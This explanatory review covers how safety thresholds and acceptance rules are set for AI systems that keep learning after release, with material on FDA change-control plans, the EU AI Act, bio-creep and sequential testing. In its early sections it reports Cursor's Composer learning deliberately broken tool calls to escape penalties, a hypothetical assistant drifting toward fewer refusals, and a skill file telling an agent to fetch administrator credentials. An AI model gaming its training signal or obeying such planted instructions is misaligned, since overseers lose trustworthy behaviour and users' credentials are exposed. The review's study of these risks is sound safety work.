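# Safety thresholds for AI systems that keep learning: how they are set and whether they carry over to other tasks, populations and benchmarks

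## What a safety threshold means for a system that keeps learning

A safety threshold for an AI system is a limit set before the system goes into use. A developer might decide, for example, that a chatbot may give harmful answers to at most 1% of dangerous requests. Evaluators test the system, compare the result with the limit, and either approve the system or send it back. This works as long as people use the version that the evaluators tested. Under continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its first release, people often use a version that the evaluators didn't test.

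*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. In January, CodeBot passes a safety evaluation because it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After that, its weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a neural network turns input into output) change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Some users argue with its refusals, most of them with a legitimate purpose, and because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns to refuse less. It also learns exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. By June, CodeBot has learned more about attacks and refuses fewer requests, although nobody attacked it and no developer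 chose to release a new version. The January report still correctly describes the January weights, but those weights are no longer in use.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it can't show how quickly a test result goes out of date, but real systems give some idea. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers discarded such examples from the training data and so never penalised them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. These behaviours are more quirks than dangers, but no test of an earlier version could have found them.

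A single change can also sharply raise a system's error rate. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, cite an agent that tests scientific hypotheses and was meant to make false claims at most 10% of the time. When researchers switched its underlying language model from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Haiku 3.5 (both now old), its estimated rate of false claims on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78.0%.

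### The ways a system can keep learning

Here, an update means any single change to a system that could alter its behaviour, such as new weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, sorts the ways a system can learn by where it keeps what it learns. A system can accumulate information within one conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. It can write to an external store that lasts from one session to the next, as chatbots with memory do. Or its parameters can change. The first two are in wide use, while the paper classes automatic weight changes after deployment as mostly research.

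Much of the learning in today's AI agents happens in text files. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes the skill, memory and configuration files that agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw rely on. If a skill file instructs an agent to fetch administrator credentials, the agent will do it unless something else stops it. Developers also edit an agent's files and tools on purpose. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises them to review past runs and put the lessons into the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), memory or tools.

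Outside language models, developers usually retrain systems periodically. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, say that most deployed reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards, stay fixed until their performance degrades and somebody retrains them. Often a model cannot stay fixed permanently. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn again for each new configuration, and the difficulty was avoiding forgetting, the loss of accuracy on older products still in operation.

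Systems that learn by updating their weights have also begun to reach customers. Cursor's Composer is one case, and Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells automatic retraining from usage feedback to companies including Harvey and Rogo, which use it for contract analysis and business valuation. This is compatible with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's statement in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models. Cursor collects data, computes new weights and tests them before releasing them, so there is still a fixed version to test, even if it lasts only five hours. CodeBot's weights, by contrast, change while it serves users, with no test in between.

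Researchers disagree about whether memory should count as continual learning. The Oxford essay excludes it because a developer can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe nearly the opposite usage in the field, which now treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts changes to the parameters, to the persistent state around the model, or to both. This broad definition is safer for setting thresholds, because *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents can acquire new safety weaknesses by retrieving stored experience while their weights stay the same. The Oxford point about deletion concerns how easily a developer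 can undo an update, which also matters, but only after somebody has noticed the harm.

### Floor, acceptance threshold and operating point

People use the word "threshold" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The safety floor is the lowest acceptable level of a measured safety property at any time, or equivalently the highest acceptable rate of a harm. An example is "at most 1% harmful answers to dangerous requests". The floor applies to the system's true behaviour, which nobody observes directly.

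The acceptance threshold is the evidence required before an update replaces the version in use. Cursor's developers run each new Composer version through their test suites and release it if they find "no significant regressions". Cursor's post puts no figure on "significant" and names no safety measure, so this threshold has no stated floor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, recommends the stricter practice of updating the model offline, testing it on new tasks, old tasks and safety limits together, and deploying it only if it meets criteria fixed beforehand.

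The operating point is a cut-off inside the system. If a filter gives every request a danger score between 0 and 1 and refuses those above 0.7, the operating point is 0.7. A developer can leave it unchanged for a year while updates push the harm rate above the acceptable limit, because the same score may come to correspond to a different level of danger. Pacchiardi and colleagues make this point about monitors that developers calibrate on the released version. As the system learns, such a monitor may raise alarms over inputs that the system now handles well, and miss kinds of failure that did not exist at release.

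Sensitivity and specificity describe how well an operating point works. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches. Specificity is the share of harmless requests that it lets through, and a harmless request that it refuses is a false positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful requests but also produces more false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

If the filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1,000 of 10,000 requests are harmful, it refuses 900 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones, so a third of its refusals are mistakes. On a service where only 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the same filter with the same cut-off refuses 90 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of its refusals are mistakes. This change in the mix of requests is one form of distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases used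 to set a threshold and the cases it is later applied to. In other forms, the sensitivity and specificity themselves change, for instance because the new users write in a language on which the filter works badly.

Success in carrying learned safe behaviour over to a new setting is also little evidence that a threshold will carry over, and the reverse is true too. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) cover examples of both in *Physical AI* (a different survey with the same main title). SafeVLA, a method that penalises unsafe actions during the training of robot models, reduced safety violations in simulation, and the improvement carried over to disturbed conditions and to some real-world pick-up tasks. KnowNo, a method by which a robot decides when to ask a human for help, depends on a cut-off that its developers choose using labelled example tasks. Its statistical guarantee covers new tasks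 of the same kind, but developers have to validate it again when the kind of task changes. A robot could well behave carefully in an unfamiliar kitchen while using a cut-off that is wrong for that kitchen.

### What to measure the floor against

A safety threshold needs a reference point, and the choice matters more as updates accumulate. Suppose the first approved version of a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.5% of dangerous requests. One option is to cap every version at a fixed rate, such as 1%. A second is to compare each update with the first approved version and allow it to be at most 0.1 percentage points worse, which keeps every version at or below 0.6%. A third is to allow the same 0.1 points but compare each update with the version it replaces. Ten updates can then raise the rate to 1.5% without any of them breaking the rule. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep.

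On this arithmetic, the incumbent is the worst choice as the only reference for a safety floor. It is popular because it is already running, does the same tasks as its proposed replacement, and can be tested on the same day with the same tests. The first version goes out of date as a reference. It may lack tools and languages that later versions have, which leaves nothing to compare, and any fault it had becomes the standard. A fixed number doesn't require an old version, but it lets the harm rate double from 0.5% before anyone has to act, and it keeps its meaning only while the test and scoring method stay the same.

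The Oxford essay suggests "drift bounds", under which a deployed model must stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested or be evaluated again. This is another way of using the first version as the reference. The weakness of measuring distance is that a small change to a system can produce a large change in harm. The essay lists drift bounds among the ideas that nobody has fully developed.

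Sun and colleagues combine a fixed threshold with a comparison to a reference analysis, in a way that others could copy. The threshold is a maximum rate of false claims. To check it efficiently, they run each new version and a reference analysis with a known error limit on the same simulated data, and count the cases in which the two disagree. The comparison makes the measurement more precise but doesn't affect what rate is acceptable.

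### What a floor costs to check

With a safety threshold of a 1% harm rate, evaluators need at least 299 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of passing *n* tests without a failure would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. Engineers have long certified mechanical and electrical parts this way, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the method to software that sorts cases into two classes.

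A test record with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 cases without a failure for a tool that turns plain language into engineering models, and rightly concludes only that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for the mixture of cases and models tested. Ruling out rarer harms takes proportionally more tests. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests without a failure.

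All this applies to a single version. Suppose a developer repeats the 299-test check at every update, and every proposed update is actually just above the floor. Each then has a 5% chance of being falsely accepted. Sun and colleagues give the chance of at least one false acceptance in *G* updates as 1 − (1 − η)^*G*, where η is the chance for each update. With η at 5%, the chance exceeds one half at the fourteenth update and reaches 99.4% at the hundredth. Real updates won't all be bad, so this is a worst case, but a floor that must hold at all times must hold in that case too.

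The simple remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the updates. With 100 updates, each check may use up 0.05%, which raises the number of clean tests per update from 299 to 757, about two and a half times as many, and brings the total to 75,700. At Composer's fastest pace, the hundredth update arrives after three weeks. The developer also has to know the number of updates in advance. Sun and colleagues avoid this by making each update's share inversely proportional to the square of its number, so that the shares add up to a finite total however many updates follow. If the whole 5% were divided this way, the first update would need 348 clean tests and the hundredth 1,265.

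The test cases must also be new each time. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an update would score perfectly on the old benchmark because it copies the correct decisions on every stored test case, but would make a false claim on everything else.

The rule can also reject good updates. A version with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half of what the floor allows, gets through 299 tests without a failure only 22% of the time, and through 757 tests about 2% of the time. Even at a harm rate of 0.1%, the chances are 74% and 47%. A developer can soften the rule by permitting some failures in a larger sample (one failure in 473 tests supports the same claim as none in 299). Approving an update still takes far more tests when its harm rate is close to the floor than when it is far below.

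This arithmetic is optimistic for some systems because they have no single update to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test after each change when every user's copy learns separately. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that an agent may act on months of accumulated memory, which evaluators would struggle to reproduce before release. Some robots also partly choose their own tasks and so influence what they learn next. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) argues that a fixed test set measures such a robot at one moment and gives little indication of how it will change. Both this paper and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend that evaluators study how behaviour changes over time.

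### The kinds of evidence

Written rules show what somebody has promised or required, but not whether the requirement keeps anyone safe. They include predetermined change control plans, through which a regulator approves a medical device's future updates in advance. Mathematical theory and simulation can show whether a requirement keeps people safe, provided that their assumptions hold, such as the independent tests in the calculation above. Controlled experiments can show that an update or an acceptance rule caused a change in measured safety, but only for the models and tasks tested. Observation of deployed systems covers real users and real harms, but software, users and working habits tend to change together, which makes causes hard to separate. Studies of measurement test the harm rate itself, on which everything else depends, since two scorers (the people or models that judge whether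 an output is unsafe) can assign different rates to the same system.

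## Thresholds written into law, guidance and developers' policies

The most detailed written rules for AI systems that change after approval come from medicine. In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which its manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell. The manufacturer usually has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Developers who want to retrain a model every few months could therefore need a new application each time.

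In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its intended updates in the original application, and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the device together with the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain, and the new final edition published in August 2025 keeps them. These are recommendations, and FDA officials stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that manufacturers don't have to have a plan.

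### What a plan contains

The plan opens with a description of modifications, which lists the planned updates. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patients or accepting images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the device and whether people or software will make the changes. The agency is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests setting boundaries on them, so a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning" (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*).

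The modification protocol comes next and covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Its acceptance criteria are acceptance thresholds as defined in the previous section. The manufacturer should keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and should generally collect it at several sites that supplied no training data. The manufacturer should also compare each updated device with both the most recent version and the original, because the comparison with the original protects against bio-creep.

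The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each update, how the updates affect one another, and their combined effect. Two updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together, for instance if one lets a skin-lesion program accept pictures from cheaper cameras and the other makes it less likely to flag faint lesions. The assessment's weakness is that it is a forecast, because the manufacturer writes it before the updates exist.

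Many devices reach the American market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has a plan for changes, the new device's manufacturer must compare it with the older device as it stood before any changes under that plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has reviewed and cleared it in a later application.

### Who chooses the numbers

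The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, and the FDA reviews them and can request revisions. The agency's examples are hypothetical and mostly use letters in place of numbers. In one, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. The retrained model must reduce them significantly while its sensitivity stays within *z*% of the original device's *y*%. According to a footnote, a completed plan should give specific criteria "whenever possible".

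Other examples use different criteria. The manufacturer of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers may make it faster as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a preset level. For a shoulder ultrasound program, both measures have to improve significantly. Some of these criteria are much stricter than others. If the original sensitivity were 90%, a five-point margin would allow 85% and a fixed floor might allow 80%, but the new figure would have to exceed 90% if improvement were required. The FDA asks manufacturers which clinical considerations they used, but gives no method for turning them into a number.

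A single threshold for all devices would make little sense, because a missed alarm in intensive care and a missed abnormality on a shoulder scan have very different consequences. But without one, two manufacturers can both meet their own acceptance criteria while accepting quite different losses.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a plan. The first version of Fibresolve used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of these researchers work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

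The second version had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Neither measure could be more than 10 percentage points lower than the first version's, a limit called the non-inferiority margin.

| Measure | Fixed floor | Version 1 | Lowest level within the margin | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% | 76.6% | 88.0% |

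For sensitivity, the floor and the margin set nearly the same limit, because the developers based the margin on the lower end of the uncertainty range for the first version's performance. For specificity, the floor is stricter than the margin, so a plan with only the margin would have been weaker.

The second version passed every test. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.2 to +9.1 points. The interval rules out a loss of 10 points but is compatible with no improvement. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the update brought "modest, directionally favorable improvements".

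Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison precise, and none of these patients had appeared in the training data. But the first version had also passed its main study on them. If developers keep testing new versions on the same 300 people, they may eventually choose one that happens to suit those people. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

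Whether the program meets its 30% sensitivity floor also depends on the mix of patients. It meets the floor across the whole group, but among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the predicted value, both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8%. A clinic that mainly saw such patients could expect a sensitivity well below the floor, even if the program had not been updated.

### When an update misses a criterion

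The manufacturer should state in its protocol that if an update fails its test and the failure can't be resolved, it will record the failure and not release the update. The earlier version stays in use. If the manufacturer releases the update anyway, it will probably need a new application, and the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which may lead to seizure or a court order.

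As an exception, the manufacturer may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is sensible when, for example, a scanner was faulty, but it also gives a bad update a second chance to pass. An unacceptable update with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 9.75% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests. The safeguard therefore depends on how well the manufacturer investigates the first failure.

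Keeping the earlier version does not help if changes in the patients or scanners have made it less accurate. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

### New tasks, new patients and single sites

Several of the FDA's examples concern whether approval for one use extends to another. In one, a manufacturer has a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and retrains it on the same images to detect a collapsed lung as well. The new function has the same sensitivity and specificity as the old one, but the manufacturer still needs a new application because the plan didn't include the new task. That seems right, since missing a collapsed lung and missing a misplaced tube cause different harms, even if both errors occur at the same rate.

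Using the device on patients outside the group for which the FDA authorised it also requires a new application. The rules for equipment are more flexible. The skin-lesion program can move to new smartphones without a new application if their cameras meet the minimum specifications in the plan and tests by a method agreed beforehand show equivalent performance. Switching to a heat-sensitive camera that the plan didn't mention would require a new application.

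The FDA distinguishes global changes, which go to every device, from local changes, which go only to particular hospitals or patients. A manufacturer that wants to make local changes must explain which local conditions justify them. In one example, the software recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular disorder, checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only at the sites concerned.

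Local changes make a plan harder to supervise because a device that differs across 40 hospitals has 40 current versions, and a result from one hospital may not apply at another. The FDA recommends that labelling include site-specific changes and accepts that monitoring may differ for local updates. It sets no minimum number of patients per site, so a small hospital could get a version tested on few patients like its own.

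In another version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer follows the plan but has to use a different reference standard, which is the method for deciding what the correct answer was. It then needs a new application, even though the plan covered the update itself. The acceptance criterion applies only to results scored with the plan's original reference standard.

### How many devices have a plan

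Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for predetermined change control plans and published the results in a JAMA Health Forum research letter, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

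Even for those 43, the public record was incomplete. The researchers found a list of modifications in 90%, a modification protocol in 83%, an arrangement for notifying users in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%. A missing item may exist in the confidential application, but without a published protocol, a hospital can't know what test an update had to pass.

The letter describes the low uptake as a possible "missed opportunity" but does not identify the barriers. Part of the explanation may be that many manufacturers don't intend to let their devices learn, and a manufacturer that intends no significant changes doesn't need a plan. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after approval, manufacturers generally lock their models once a device is authorised.

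Counting plans doesn't show whether they keep patients safe. Researchers would have to compare harm before and after updates, or between similar devices with and without plans. The FDA's database of adverse events is a poor source for this because *AEGIS* points out that a gradual decline in a model's performance isn't a reportable event. An update could make a program miss slightly more disease every month without producing a report.

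### The European rule

The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software for selecting job applicants. Once the Act's duties for these systems apply, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. Article 43(4) requires another assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

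When a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The main difficulty, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, is that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this advance description must be.

The provider of a hiring program might write that it will retrain the program every month and that the program's error rates for men and women will never differ by more than two percentage points. If the gap then grows to five points, the system has left the range the provider described. If the provider had written only that it would retrain the program every month, the description would contain no safety floor, and the provider could argue that it had planned for whatever the retraining produced. Article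 43(4) sets no numerical limit, so its strength depends on how much detail assessors demand.

European medical devices also fall under a separate regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update may currently trigger a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell models that don't change. The proposed reform would introduce predetermined change control plans in Europe too. These plans would cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, which is a limitation for systems meant to learn from unforeseen cases.

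### What developers' thresholds measure

Developers write many of the thresholds for general-purpose models. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares what three developers have written about cyberattacks.

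OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyber abilities. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach "Critical" is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Google DeepMind has a single level, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's earlier policy described dangerous cyber abilities but said the exact threshold was still unclear. The February 2026 version dropped the category.

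These are capability thresholds, which concern what a model is able to do. Reaching one triggers stronger safeguards. A safety floor concerns how often the system causes harm with its safeguards in place. A model that could carry out serious attacks but refused nearly every request for them would cross the capability threshold and stay within the floor. A weak model that attempted every harmful request would breach the floor without reaching the threshold. CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant from the previous section, learns more about attacks and also refuses less, so a developer who tested only its capability or only its refusals would miss part of the change.

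For a system that keeps learning, it also matters when the developer has to test again. Anterola and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that nine of twelve published safety policies include requirements on how often to evaluate. A developer that released a version every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer, and evaluated it every three months would evaluate about one version in 430. A rule tied to the size of a change would suit such a system better than a fixed schedule, provided that somebody could estimate the size without running the full evaluation.

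### A common threshold for different companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds differently, so the same model can reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose to translate both thresholds into expected harm. They call the result a common "floor", a minimum strictness that companies may exceed. This is different from a safety floor for one system.

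For each kind of attack, expected annual harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If a model enables them to make 1,500 attempts, of which 3% succeed, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. The researchers add up this extra harm across all kinds of attack and multiply it by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 if the company publishes the weights, since anyone can then remove the safeguards.

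Under this adjustment, a company could breach the common threshold by offering an unchanged model to more people, and no test of the model's behaviour would detect the breach.

The method also shows why a small improvement in capability can matter a lot. An attack with many stages succeeds only if every stage does, so the researchers multiply the stages' chances of success. They use results from a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, that would rise to about 19%. An acceptance rule that allowed each update to be slightly more capable per step could therefore permit a large increase in danger.

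The inputs are much less certain than the formula. The researchers assume that cyber losses worldwide would be $500 billion a year without AI, based on an estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the success rates, attack volumes and release factors themselves and describe them as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. For AI systems that automate AI research, they propose checking whether a new model breaks the existing trend in the speed of AI progress, instead of estimating harm. The proposal gives companies a way to compare their thresholds and shows which measurements are missing, but it doesn't yet provide a number that a regulator could adopt for cyber risk.

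### Arguing that an updated system is still safe

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often justify a system with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a chatbot, the claim might be that it gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of dangerous requests, and the evidence might be 299 tests without a failure. If the developer then retrains the chatbot, it has to run new tests or explain why the results from the old version still apply.

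Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer reusable patterns for safety cases in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, including one for updating and redeploying a system. They want developers to revise the safety case as test results and monitoring data come in, and to keep each version so that outsiders can trace what changed. A safety case has an advantage over a pass mark alone because the developer must write down why a test result supports the safety claim, so a reviewer can see which updates would undermine it.

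The same researchers point to a weakness in many AI safety cases. Developers often argue that a system is no worse than an existing one, which may be a person or an older program that nobody formally certified. If each updated version becomes the baseline for the next, the safety case is open to bio-creep unless its main claim also includes a fixed floor.

A safety case also relies on its owner knowing that the system has been updated. Lee and colleagues note that many organisations build applications on language models that another company maintains and may change without notice. A government office that uses such a model to assess contract bids could have a careful safety case for a version it no longer runs.

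## Theory of accepting one update after another

The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the most recent version and the original, and statistical theory can show what each comparison protects against. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem soon after the agency first suggested approving updates in advance, in a discussion paper that contained no specific acceptance rules. They assume that a manufacturer may propose any update, including a bad one made only to have a new version to sell, and that an automatic rule accepts or rejects each proposal based only on its test results.

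### When an update is acceptable

Feng and colleagues judge an update against a reference version, which may be the incumbent or an older one. The update is acceptable if it loses no more than the non-inferiority margin on any measure and gains on at least one. If *m* is a score on which higher is better and ε is the margin, then *m*(new) ≥ *m*(old) − ε must hold for every measure, and *m*(new) > *m*(old) for at least one.

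Suppose a reference version has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 each, and the margin is 0.05. An update with a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.76 is acceptable. An update with 0.90 and 0.74 is not, because specificity falls by more than the margin, and no gain in sensitivity can make up for that. An update with 0.79 and 0.79 is also unacceptable, because it improves neither measure.

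With a margin of zero, a chain of acceptable updates could never make the system worse on any measure, because each version would be at least as good as the last. But tests have sampling error and can't establish that a loss is exactly zero, so developers would reject most updates that leave one measure unchanged. A margin above zero solves this problem but makes bio-creep possible, because version B can be acceptable relative to A, and C relative to B, while C is unacceptable relative to A.

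### A decline in acceptable steps

Feng and colleagues construct a case in which this happens quickly. The margin is 0.05. Each proposed update lowers one measure by 0.025, half the margin, and raises the other by 0.0125, with the two measures alternating. If both start at 0.80, the first update moves them to 0.775 and 0.8125, and the second moves both to 0.7875. Every pair of updates therefore lowers both measures by 0.0125. After twenty updates both have fallen by 0.125, to 0.675, although each update was acceptable relative to the previous version.

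A manufacturer could get into this situation without meaning to, for instance by using fewer measurements per patient to make a program cheaper to run, or by repeatedly fitting the program too closely to the training data.

Comparing each update with the first version stops the decline at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures. But once a system has improved, this rule can accept an update that makes it worse. If sensitivity and specificity have both risen from 0.70 to 0.80, the rule accepts an update that lowers both to 0.71, because that is still better than the first version.

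The most cautious policy that Feng and colleagues consider requires an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. Unless an update is approved by mistake, no measure can fall more than one margin below the best level that any approved version reached, so the lower limit rises as the system improves. The procedure tests the update against the approved versions in order, oldest first, and stops at the first failure. It can use the same error rate for each comparison, because a bad update is approved only if it wrongly passes the comparison with the first version relative to which it is unacceptable.

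That limits the error for one update. To limit the error over many updates, the policy has an error budget, which caps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In the simulations, the cap was 0.2 for a window of fifteen rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window.

### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues simulated these policies on programs that sort cases into two classes, running each setting 50 times. The table shows sensitivities, and the specificity results are nearly the same.

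| Policy | Final level, deteriorating proposals | Average level, mixed proposals | Average level, large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 76.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the incumbent | 71.5% | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 76.6% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
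| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

When the proposed updates got progressively worse, comparing each one with the incumbent let sensitivity fall by about seven points. The policy accepted only about nine updates in 200 rounds, presumably because a gain of 0.0125 is hard to confirm on limited data. With more data, the tests would have been more powerful and harmful updates would have passed more easily, so sensitivity would have fallen further.

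Comparing with the incumbent did best on mixed proposals, which improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of worsening and ten of improvement. This method tests each proposal at an error rate of 5%, whereas spreading an error budget of 0.2 evenly over the window leaves little more than 1% per proposal and so delays the approval of good updates. Comparing with the first version did poorly on these proposals because it approved about 42 updates and repeatedly let the system get worse.

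The error budget lowered performance by 0.4 points in the mixed case but prevented a loss of 6.3 points in the deteriorating one, which seems a worthwhile trade-off. It lowered performance more when every proposal improved both measures by 4%, a setting the researchers designed to be unfavourable to it. In another simulation, a developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset, and all the policies that allowed updates ended at a sensitivity of 95% or 96%. A cautious policy can catch up in that situation because small improvements accumulate until the test can detect them.

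If the window has no end, the budget never comes back, and the policy eventually accepts almost nothing. Feng and colleagues also tried a variant that adds to the budget whenever a new version proves better than the last "benchmark", an earlier version that had passed the same stricter test. They count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could otherwise inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable relative to each other. They still doubt that a fully automatic policy can offer both permanent error control and fast approval, and they suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years.

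### A test that can stop early

AI agents that rewrite their own prompts may propose hundreds of changes in a single run. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports that such agents usually keep a change if the score on a small test set goes up. Even a useless change often passes, because scores on small samples vary by chance. *PACE* replaces this rule with a test in the form of a bet.

The developer runs the incumbent and the proposed update on the same cases, one at a time, and skips any case that both get right or both get wrong, because it doesn't show which is better. A case counts as a win for the update if only the update is right, and as a loss if only the incumbent is right. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of the current wealth on the update each time the two disagree, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The update replaces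 the incumbent as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the cases run out first, the incumbent stays.

Eight straight wins are enough, since they bring the wealth to 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, while seven bring it to only 17.1. If one loss came first, the update needs ten wins, because nine bring the wealth to 0.5 × 1.5⁹, or about 19.2, just short of the threshold.

The number 20 corresponds to an error rate of 5%. If the update is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of the disagreements. The next bet then multiplies the wealth by at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1 on average, so the expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. Suppose that the wealth for such an update has a probability *q* of ever reaching 20. A developer who stopped at that moment would hold at least 20 in a share *q* of all runs and a positive amount in the rest, for an average of at least 20*q*. Since the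 average can't exceed 1, *q* is at most 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever reaching *c*.

The developer can check the wealth after each case and stop as soon as it reaches 20, because the 5% limit covers the chance that a useless update's wealth ever gets there. With an ordinary 5% test, a developer who retests after every new case and stops at the first significant result will almost certainly accept a useless update, given enough cases.

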